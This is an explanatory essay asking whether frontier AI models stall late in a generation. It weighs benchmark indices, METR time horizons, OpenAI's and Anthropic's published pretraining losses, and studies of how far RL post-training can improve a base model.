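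On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5. Astra's first results also varied by test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored two points higher than Sol on a coding index while using a third as many tokens, but the company's general index showed no gain that day.

Some of the disagreement comes from uneven progress across subjects. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on a mathematics-only version of the ECI, but 164 on a software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A mathematician and a programmer who both moved from Fable 5.1 to Astra could have had opposite experiences. Very hard tests can also show gains that barely change a general index. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two, and no other model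 had solved any.

Later versions have continued to improve. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models now lead the ECI. Fable 5.2 must therefore have overtaken the original GPT-6 Astra, which was two points ahead of Fable 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic's Fable 5 series was still gaining ability five months after its launch. Hong also gave both models real work tasks from Epoch AI, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

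### When each laboratory sped up

Record scores across the industry show no sign of levelling off. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models before that. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a score of 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra came out.

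The industry record can rise steadily even when progress at each company is uneven, because a different company can set the next record. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did not improve on GPT-5 in November 2025, but the record rose that month because Google released Gemini 3 Pro. None of the models from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5 set a record on the index, so their fast and slow periods did not affect the industry trend.

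METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one company more closely. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data, including scores on AECI, an internal index similar to the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main result, that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's broader estimate, relayed in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

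If that is right, Anthropic's acceleration began in the middle of the Claude 4 series, shortly before Opus 4.5, which is the opposite of a late-generation stall. But outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People also disagree about what is causing the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of it, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that figure to shorten their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The blogger nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year. The post points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, and that each company's growth doubled once, with Anthropic's showing no such change in 2024 but roughly doubling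 in late 2025.

nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced a year earlier. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's jump, because agents weren't yet good enough. The argument shows that a doubling can happen without much help from AI, but not that Anthropic's did, and Anthropic was already selling reasoning models well before late 2025. For the question of stalls, both explanations have the same consequence. A company's pace can change sharply at a moment that has nothing to do with where one generation ends and the next begins.

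METR's assessment also includes unreleased Anthropic models. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic finished training one of these, Model 4, in September or October 2026. It scored 178.6 on AECI, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, from a family of models larger than Opus. (AECI and ECI use different scales, so these scores can't be compared with the ones above.) A generation's public models can therefore seem to stop improving while their developer has a better model it hasn't released.

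Two other internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, give more direct evidence of what later training adds. On METR's graph, each has the same date as a public model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user who replotted the graph takes the matching dates to mean that the models in each pair are checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) from the same pretraining run (dprkay, 2026). The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate.

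If the models in each pair do share a base model, the gap between two finished versions of one base model can be quite small. But matching dates are weak evidence of a shared base model, and AECI has large margins of error. Both models in a pair have presumably also had a great deal of post-training, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much post-training added in total.

The same user suggests a reason for the slow patch in spring 2026. Anthropic had by then built the first Mythos model, which was much better than Opus 4.7, and may have spent less computation than usual on training Opus 4.7. The later Opus models then improved very quickly, perhaps because Anthropic could train them on the output of Mythos. On this account, Opus slowed down because Anthropic put its effort into another model, rather than because the method had stopped working. This is speculation, and the slow patch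 itself is uncertain, since Anthropic's own calculation on AECI put Opus 4.7 about one point above the trend of its earlier models.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete half the time, offer a check that doesn't depend on the ECI's formula. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute spending and companies could no longer expand RL so quickly.

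The slowdown hadn't begun by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The old tasks had become too short to measure the best models well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

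Time horizons show the trend over years better than the difference between two neighbouring versions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases. If horizons double every four months, the horizons of two versions released ten weeks apart should differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

The time horizons themselves are much less certain than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in how long each task takes a person. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Such errors affect old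 and new models alike, so they mostly cancel out in comparisons between them.

METR's update also included work that a program can't easily grade, and the models did much worse on it. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results could help explain why users and benchmarks disagree, though they don't show whether judgement improved within any generation. Most tests in these indices have checkable answers, and RL works best on tasks that do. A user whose work depends on taste or judgement may therefore see less progress than either measure implies.

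The same question arose in a dispute about AI-written patches (proposed changes to a program's code). METR had asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. An essay in March 2026 then argued that maintainers would be no more likely to merge such patches from later models than from earlier ones. If so, benchmark scores rose without the code becoming more acceptable to maintainers.

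The objections to this essay are strong, and they make the study poor evidence that capability had stopped rising. The data covered only a handful of models, so either a flat line or a moderate rise would fit. They ended before the releases of November and December 2025, which many programmers saw as a turning point. The models had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor would. Maintainers also reject working code over style or local convention, problems that a better harness or a page of instructions might fix. The study is still good evidence that test scores overstate how usable a model's code is.

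More recent data from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon kept growing between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Those months include the change from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, so an ageing generation can't explain the slow growth.

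### How an analysis can create or hide a stall

At 14 points a year, an update that arrives after ten weeks should add 2.7 points. The margin of error on a recent score is often about 2 points either way. If a model improves at exactly this pace through four updates and the errors are independent, each update has about a 22% chance of appearing to add less than half its true gain. The chance that this happens at least once in the four updates is over 60%. Anyone who looks through a finished series for a slow patch will therefore usually find one, even if progress was steady. Measurement error could easily explain the slow step to Opus 4.7.

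The problem is worse for the newest models. The 90% interval for GPT-5.1 is 2.3 points wide, while the one for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4. Few benchmarks are hard enough to separate the best models, which also score far above 150, the higher of the scale's two fixed points. A test for a late stall depends most on the latest versions in a generation, which the index measures least precisely.

Even the meaning of "slower" depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat as the next, so a change of slope may come from the measure and not from the model. The ECI provides an example. Ho and colleagues found that abilities on the index predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), through this formula:

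time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Opus's ECI score rose only about a third as fast from 4.6 to 4.8 as it had from 4.5 to 4.6. The slowdown is smaller if we convert the scores to task lengths with the published formula, in which each extra point corresponds to tasks about 17% longer. On that scale, the number of minutes added per day fell only to about two thirds of its earlier rate. The converted figures are rough because the formula comes from older models, but neither scale is the one correct measure of progress.

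Analysts can also choose where a trend breaks after they have seen the data. METR found that Anthropic's growth had risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate. dprkay got 1.63 by allowing for a one-off jump with the first Mythos model as well as a change of slope, and 1.69 by starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of that model. Epoch AI tried to guard against this in its April 2026 study of acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data and checking how well each predicted the later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, but several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. Epoch AI could not settle the shape of the curve with more than three years of data from the whole industry, so five releases from one company are too few to settle it.

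Tracking only record scores can instead hide a stall, because a record never falls. When companies release models more often, they also have more chances to set a record, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing lines between the records and comparing progress day by day. Its conclusion held, but the check still leaves out models that didn't set a record, and a disappointing late version is likely to be one of them.

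## What does pretraining loss show about where the gains came from?

Benchmark scores show how much a finished model has improved, but not which stage of training produced the improvement. Pretraining loss measures the base model alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published their pretraining losses in late 2026. OpenAI's base models hardly improved from 2023 to late 2025, while the products built on them improved a great deal. In 2026 its base models began to improve several times faster, without a matching jump in the capability indices.

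### How to calculate log-perplexity

To measure log-perplexity, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training and runs the model over it. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The developer looks up the probability of the token that really comes next, takes its natural logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages the results over all N tokens:

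log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Raschka illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose two base models start from "I" and give the other three words these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | −ln p | Model B | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 40% | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
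| Average | | 2.07 | | 1.84 |

Model B assigns the correct word twice the probability that Model A does for one word in three, which lowers its loss by 0.23. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or log-perplexity, so it is 7.9 for A and 6.3 for B. A's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among eight equally likely words.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A token takes fewer bits to store if the model gave it a higher probability, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

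The loss cannot reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model. For example, a programmer may name a variable "total" or "result" for no particular reason. The measured loss is the sum of this unavoidable part and the model's error, and nobody knows how large each part is. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 could therefore mean that a small share of the model's error is gone, or most of it.

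Developers measure loss on the base model, before RL begins. Two products with the same base model therefore have the same pretraining loss, even if their later training differs. If a new version is much better but its base model's loss has not changed, the improvement probably came from later training, longer reasoning or the harness.

The inference isn't conclusive, because loss and capability can diverge for odd reasons. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur in real text, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

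### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one internal model, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki hopes developers will use such figures to set shared safety standards, and acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

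The numbers look small, but the differences matter:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | about 45% or higher |

(The last column is a geometric mean because loss is an average of logarithms.) A gain of five percentage points per token compounds over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.80 gives the correct passage about 60,000 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does. It would also compress OpenAI's code into about 12% less space.

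Cotra and Denain, with their colleague at METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

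The earlier trend line also hides how unevenly loss fell. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The flat stretch that Mowshowitz described on Don't Worry About the Vase followed, and it ended with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later.

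Anthropic responded within two weeks with its own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's loss has also fallen, and METR thinks it has probably fallen faster in 2026 than before. According to Techkoll, METR finds this acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies used different test text, so nobody can tell from the two curves whose base models are better.

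Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main reservation about basing limits on AI development on loss, as Techkoll reports, is that large-scale RL greatly raised capability on measures such as the ECI while barely changing the loss. This also matters for judging whether capability has stalled. Kaplan is not a neutral source, since Anthropic had already said it preferred capability tests to loss as a basis for limits. But OpenAI, which favours using loss, has published data that show the same pattern.

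### Better models on nearly the same base

OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 153 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That gain of about 27 points exceeds the 20 points that Epoch AI sets as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The loss of OpenAI's main base models hardly changed over the same period, so better text prediction was not the main reason GPT-5.2 was so much better than GPT-4.

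GPT-4o and o3 are a more direct comparison. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in November 2024 and announced the reasoning model o3 in December. The AI Futures Project thinks this first version of o3 used GPT-4o's base model. If so, the two had the same pretraining loss.

o3 probably scored more than 13 points higher on the ECI than that version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 129.4, and o3's predecessor, o1, had already scored 142.7. GPT-4o had been improving by only about one point a year, and at that pace a 13-point gain would have taken over a decade.

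These lineages are guesses, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead. That would hardly change the conclusion, because GPT-4.1 also came out during the flat stretch.

Some of o3's advantage came from using far more tokens to reason before answering. This still counts as a capability gain, because GPT-4o could not have matched o3 just by writing more. OpenAI had to train o3 to reason in a way that made the extra tokens useful.

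GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar pretraining losses, but their later training was very different. GPT-4.5 answered without a long chain of reasoning, while GPT-5.5 benefited from more than a year of further work on RL and agents. At least by this measure, OpenAI had built a base model of roughly GPT-5.5's quality by early 2025, but that was not enough to produce a model as capable as GPT-5.5.

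All of these comparisons involve one company and a few models. Ivanov tested the relationship more broadly, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after every model's knowledge cutoff, then fitted a formula of this kind:

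ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

The last term means that if two base models predict text equally well, the finished model released a year later will score 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

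The 6.9-point figure covers everything that improved over time apart from loss, including better RL, longer reasoning and training on the output of stronger models. It comes from comparing different models, not from following one base model through successive rounds of training. It therefore shows that newer methods get more out of a base model of a given quality, but not that a developer can keep improving one base model indefinitely. Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to closed frontier models.

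If it did apply, many real gains would be hard to see. At 6.9 points a year, an update after ten weeks would add 1.3 points to the index, which is less than the usual margin of error on a score. A company could improve a model steadily without changing its base, and the index might still show no gain from one version to the next.

This evidence partly supports and partly undermines the claim that capability stalls within a generation. Capability can keep rising on an unchanged base model, as it did from GPT-4o to o1 and o3. But GPT-4o's 2024 updates, which came from the same period of flat loss, barely improved its score on the index. The reasoning models improved more because OpenAI had found a new way to train them. Loss can show that a gain came from outside pretraining, but it can't be used to predict whether the next round of post-training will bring one.

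The sceptic has a better argument about the GPT-5 series, defined by name. The series improved at least as fast late in its run as at the start, which counts against a stall. But loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so the later versions also had better base models, and the series might have stalled if OpenAI had kept the old base. The ECI can't settle this, because the early versions also gained about 10 points a year while loss was flat.

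### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

One explanation is that AI now does or speeds up much of the research that improves pretraining. METR's assessment of Anthropic attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI's help, and OpenAI's engineers have similar tools. A METR employee quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. More efficient pretraining would lower the loss even if a company bought no more chips.

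However, this is weak evidence about OpenAI's curve because the assessment covered a different company. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short forum posts, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI could then apply all its delayed improvements together and use computing power that it had not previously been able to put into pretraining.

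The dates are consistent with this explanation. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw infers that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few scale-ups, especially if they overlapped. The SemiAnalysis engineers' description of GPT-5.5 as the first release from a new, larger pretraining run also fits. gw doesn't claim that the explanation is definitely right, but thinks it is the best one so far and that METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

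The average rate of decline gives this account some support. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.91 to below 0.80 in about three years and eight months. If it ended only slightly below 0.80, it fell by an average of about 0.03 a year, not much faster than the 0.022 a year that METR measured before 2026. A company that made progress at a fairly even pace but could not use it until 2026 would have a loss curve much like OpenAI's. The more OpenAI's base models lagged behind its research before 2026, the less acceleration there is to explain.

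Anthropic's curve also partly supports the backlog explanation. If the bend came mostly from a backlog at OpenAI, a company without one should have a milder bend, and Anthropic does. But a problem that only OpenAI had can't explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster at all. Either that change is noise, or something industry-wide, such as more computing power or help from AI, also contributed.

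Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI had mainly trained bigger models for longer, the new points would follow the old relationship between computation and loss. If it had found better methods, the new models would have a lower loss than that relationship predicts. The redrawn chart still couldn't show whether people or AI systems had found those methods.

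Later results may help answer that question, because the fast decline in loss would end once a backlog ran out but continue if research had sped up for good. OpenAI's internal model has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fast decline had not ended by November. But gw's account would also predict this if the last of the delayed scale-ups had not yet reached the public.

### Could the curve be misleading?

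Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. One concern is that the test text is all code. Developers have put more code into their training data, so newer models might predict code better without improving at much else. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of problem explains the curve, but notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

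Code is probably a reasonable sample of what a base model can predict. The best evidence comes from Ivanov, who measured the open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. Models that did well on one did well on the others, and the estimate of progress at fixed loss was nearly the same whichever text was used.

OpenAI's test may still favor newer models, because the company's own codebase is unusual. If OpenAI trains newer models on other files from the same codebase, they will learn its internal tools and coding habits, making the held-out files easier to predict. Parts of the test text may also resemble the output of recent models, on which OpenAI trains their successors. Nobody outside the company can check either possibility. The small amount of text is less of a problem than it sounds when comparing models, since they all predicted the same tokens and an unusually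 hard file would raise every score.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k. GPT-4o and o4-mini used a newer one called o200k, according to OpenAI's documentation for its two downloadable gpt-oss models. The version in gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, about twice as many as cl100k. A tokenizer with a bigger vocabulary can often cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens.

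Because log-perplexity is an average per token, changing the tokenizer can change a model's score even if the model predicts the text no better or worse than before. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a total loss of 910, for an average of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 0.96. A model that still averaged 0.91 with the new tokenizer would have reduced its total loss by 5%.

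If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide some progress in pretraining. Part of the 27-point rise in the ECI would then have come from better base models. If GPT-4o and the first o3 shared a base, the problem can't affect the comparison between them. It also can't easily explain the break in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again around that time. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting each model's loss so it didn't depend on the tokenizer.

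### Why the capability indices show no matching break

If better base models make better products, a sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss should visibly affect capability. Techkoll reports that METR finds no break in trend in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI).

Progress may still have sped up modestly. OpenAI's ECI score rose by about 10 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2. It then rose by about 12 in the nine months to GPT-6 Astra, after a rough correction for changes to the index. The pace therefore increased from about 10 points a year to about 16, but the difference is no larger than its margin of error. It is also far short of a sevenfold increase, which would have meant about 70 points a year.

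To explain this, three METR researchers proposed on 5 December that models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning will score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has barely changed. According to Techkoll, the researchers believe the balance between these two sources of progress has varied over time at OpenAI. Both indices let models use output tokens fairly freely, so they reflect both kinds of improvement, while pretraining loss reflects only how well the base model predicts text.

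On this account, OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came mostly from getting more out of long reasoning. In 2026 the base models improved much faster, and better use of tokens made up a smaller share of the total gain. Overall capability could therefore have grown fairly steadily even though the gains from each source were uneven.

The idea fits an earlier mismatch in the opposite direction. OpenAI's ECI growth doubled, as nostalgebraist pointed out, but the company's loss showed no matching, lasting change in trend in 2024.

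It also fits the lack of acceleration that Epoch AI found on WeirdML V2. Models that had become better mainly at using long reasoning and tools would gain less on such a restrictive test. Epoch AI suggests a slightly different explanation, that recent RL training has not focused on such restricted settings. It also warns that the effects of RL, reasoning tokens and larger computing budgets are hard to separate because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

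However, METR's explanation requires one source of progress to have slowed down at about the time the other sped up, and by about the right amount. That coincidence is more plausible if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from post-training to pretraining, but there is no direct evidence that it did. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and says the note doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. Alternatively, the test text might exaggerate the improvement in the base models, or OpenAI might not yet have learned to get the most out of them.

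An evaluator could test METR's idea by running OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tasks with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. The limit would remove much of the benefit of long reasoning, so if METR is right, scores should rise slowly until GPT-5.2 and faster from GPT-5.3. People who use models at low effort would then have had the least reason to notice progress before 2026, and more reason since.

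## Can further training of the same base model run out of gains?

OpenAI's first reasoning models made huge gains with almost the same base model, so post-training can clearly add a lot, but it's less clear that it can keep doing so. Experiments on smaller models show that one RL method, applied to one base model and one set of problems, has diminishing returns. They also show that developers can often raise the limit on gains without a new base model by changing the method, the problems or the length of the reasoning.

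### The S-shaped curve of RL training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how scores rise during RL. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Every 100 steps they gave the model 1,000 problems that it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of correct answers. After a quick rise at the start, the scores followed this curve:

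R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far and R(C) is the score at that point. The other symbols are fixed for each run:

- **R₀** is the score before RL.
- **A** is the ceiling, which the score approaches as compute grows without limit.
- **C_mid** is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the score rises around that halfway point.

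Their standard recipe let the model write about 14,000 tokens per answer. It had a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. Allowing about 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling to 64.5% but also raised C_mid to 11,272 GPU-hours, with a B of 1.89. The table shows what the formula gives for these values, assuming that both runs start from a score of 30%.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
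|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45.3% | 31.9% |
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 36.1% |
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 45.3% |
| 20,000 | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| 40,000 | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| 80,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

With shorter answers, doubling the compute from 5,000 to 10,000 hours adds 4.5 points, but doubling it from 20,000 to 40,000 adds only 0.4. If a developer released a version at each doubling, users would correctly see a late-generation stall. The run with longer answers does far worse for the first 20,000 hours but ends up ahead, though when it overtakes depends on the assumed starting score. So a developer whose model has stopped improving may have reached the limit of its training recipe rather than of its base model.

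Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 closely followed its prediction. But the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% from the same data, while the real scores were levelling off near 65%.

Many runs end before their scores plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at a point most developers with limited compute can't reach. Before that, the score rises by about the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. In maths, a line fitted to this trend predicted scores reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit it. Microsoft AI (2026) built the RL system for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep scores rising in this way over many thousands of steps.

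Progress can seem to stall even when there is no limit in sight. Suppose a model has had one unit of RL compute, and the developer adds one more unit for each new version. The second update will gain only 58% as much as the first, and the third 42%. To keep the gains equal, the developer has to multiply the compute each time. Developers could do this for a while because RL initially used so little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. This is why *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow once RL became a sizable share of spending.

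### Which choices raised the ceiling?

Several changes raised the ceiling in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 61% | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048 answers per update) | 61% | 64.5% |
| A much larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 61% | 71% |

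A better loss function, the rule that turns grades into changes to the network, also raised the performance ceiling by a large margin. Other choices mostly reduced the compute needed to approach the ceiling. These included how the developer averages the loss over answers, how it scales the rewards, whether it penalises long answers, and whether it runs answer generation and training side by side so that neither waits for the other.

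Changes to training don't divide neatly into those that raise the ceiling and those that only affect speed. Khatri and colleagues list the choice and order of problems among the things that mainly affect speed, but in one of their tests, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says the design of the loss affects efficiency, which doesn't match Khatri and colleagues' results with weaker recipes. When they reversed one choice at a time in their finished recipe, nearly every version had about the same ceiling, within a margin of error of two points. The more precise arithmetic, which had added nine points earlier, made little difference there. The same change can therefore raise the ceiling of a poor recipe but only speed up a good one.

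The largest gain came from a different base model. Llama 4 Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence more systematically in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total compute for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

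A smaller experiment with a language model trained on maths showed the same pattern. If the pattern holds for frontier models, a new base model would raise the starting point and make the next round of RL more productive, producing the bigger jumps that users associate with a new generation. A developer that has done little RL on a strong base model would also have plenty left to gain from doing more.

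### Does RL add ability or make it easier to draw out?

There is a more basic reason to expect a limit. RL can reward only answers that the model produces, so perhaps it just makes the model give its best existing answers more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)

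The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time, while the RL-trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. RL has then raised pass@1 from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the RL-trained model only one.

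Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and several others with their RL-trained versions, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained versions won with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 maths problems held out from training:

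| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of grade-school maths questions. Of the 25 problems the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Results were similar on programming problems, which are also hard to pass by guessing. Distillation, by contrast, raised a model's scores at every number of attempts, presumably because the stronger teacher supplied solutions that the student did not have.

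The effect isn't universal in their data. On MATH500, an easier set, all six RL algorithms they compared slightly raised the score with 256 attempts, though the base model already scored 96.2%. They also left open whether much longer RL, or RL on tasks with many steps, would give different results.

### The replies

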